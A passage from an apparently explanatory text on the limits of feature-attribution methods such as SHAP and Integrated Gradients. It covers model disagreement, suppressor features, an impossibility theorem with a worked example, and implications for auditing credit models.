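Explanations can also differ because the models differ. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Among pairs of models with the same predictions, SHAP's feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. The rankings agreed much more between models of the same type, such as two tree ensembles, than between a tree ensemble and a linear model. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions for the tree ensemble and age for the linear model.

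Both explanations may still be faithful. The linear model 0.9x1 + 0.4x2 − 0.5, with the same cut-off of 0.5, gives "yes" for exactly the same inputs as the two-switch model. Its SHAP values at (1, 1, 1) are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, while the two-switch model's are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The scores differ because the models' numerical outputs differ before the cut-off is applied, and each set of scores correctly describes its own model.

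Retraining the same network can have a similar effect. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks that differed only in their random seed. The paper contrasts this with the axiom of implementation invariance, but the axiom requires maps to match only when networks compute the same function, and networks with about the same accuracy need not do so. The low correlation is still a reason for doctors to be cautious about using such a map to draw conclusions about hearts rather than just about one network.

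Even a perfectly faithful score can mislead. Suppose x1 measures a signal plus background noise, x2 measures only the noise, and the model computes x1 − x2 to recover the signal. The model needs x2, even though x2 by itself is unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and reports that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and counterfactuals can all give them importance. This importance correctly reflects what the model uses, but it would mislead someone looking for measurements associated with a disease.

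### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Knowing all five choices would still leave some questions open. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

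Their theorem concerns questions about how the output responds when one feature moves a limited distance from its present value, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. A model with a single feature shows the problem. Take the input x = 1, a baseline of 0 and two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The functions f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 for both functions. Near x = 1, however, f increases with x, while g equals 2 − x and decreases. The user therefore cannot tell from the score whether raising x would increase or decrease the output.

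The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions. First, the feature must be continuous, with room to vary on both sides of its current value. Second, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as a baseline of zero usually does. Third, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this third condition.

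A user then applies some test to the scores to decide between the two behaviours. Let specificity be the test's lowest chance of recognising the first behaviour in any model that has it, and sensitivity its lowest chance of recognising the second. For every test that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing achieves equality. In the example, a test that outputs "falling" with probability p when the score is 1 is correct for g with probability p and for f with probability 1 − p, which sum to 1 for any p. The proof works because a model can be changed far from the input to give the score any desired value, without changing the model's behavior near the input.

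The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties. It does not apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes, or to linear models, where most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour. It also does not apply directly to the two-switch model, whose inputs take only two values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few values. Finally, it describes the worst case over a class of models, and training might rarely produce models like g.

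Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the effects with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of the effect and at identifying which features had a large effect. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image tests measured the effects of individual pixels, which few users care about, so they are weaker evidence about whether a heat map can identify an important region.

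The researchers' remedy is to define the question precisely and test it directly on the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, change that feature at random within the relevant range and see whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the range has length δ, and the effect to detect has size ε, then n runs detect it with probability

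1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five runs raise the chance to 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. That is many runs for one question about one image, but the answer comes with a guarantee that SHAP's scores cannot provide with any amount of computation.

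### Consequences for audits

Explanations can be altered while a model's predictions stay the same, so an auditor cannot treat a company's explanations as proof of how its model makes decisions, even after confirming that the predictions are accurate. This problem can arise when the company acts in good faith. Thackshanaramana points out that audits typically check a model's accuracy and report its SHAP values without testing whether an equally accurate model would produce different explanations. If it would, a lender's choice of model also determines which reasons its applicants receive.

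Auditors can rely more on explanations if they fix the method and its settings in advance and compute the explanations themselves. They also need to check that they are testing the model the company uses, which they can do by comparing its outputs with a sample of recorded decisions. For a specific concern, a direct test is better than any of the scores. For example, to find out whether a credit model uses applicants' sex, an auditor can change that entry in real records and count how many decisions change.

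Changing the entry for an applicant's race tests only whether the model uses that entry. A model that never receives race can still treat racial groups differently by using postcodes, and this test would not reveal it. To detect that, the auditor has to compare decisions between groups, which requires data about the applicants but no explanation method.
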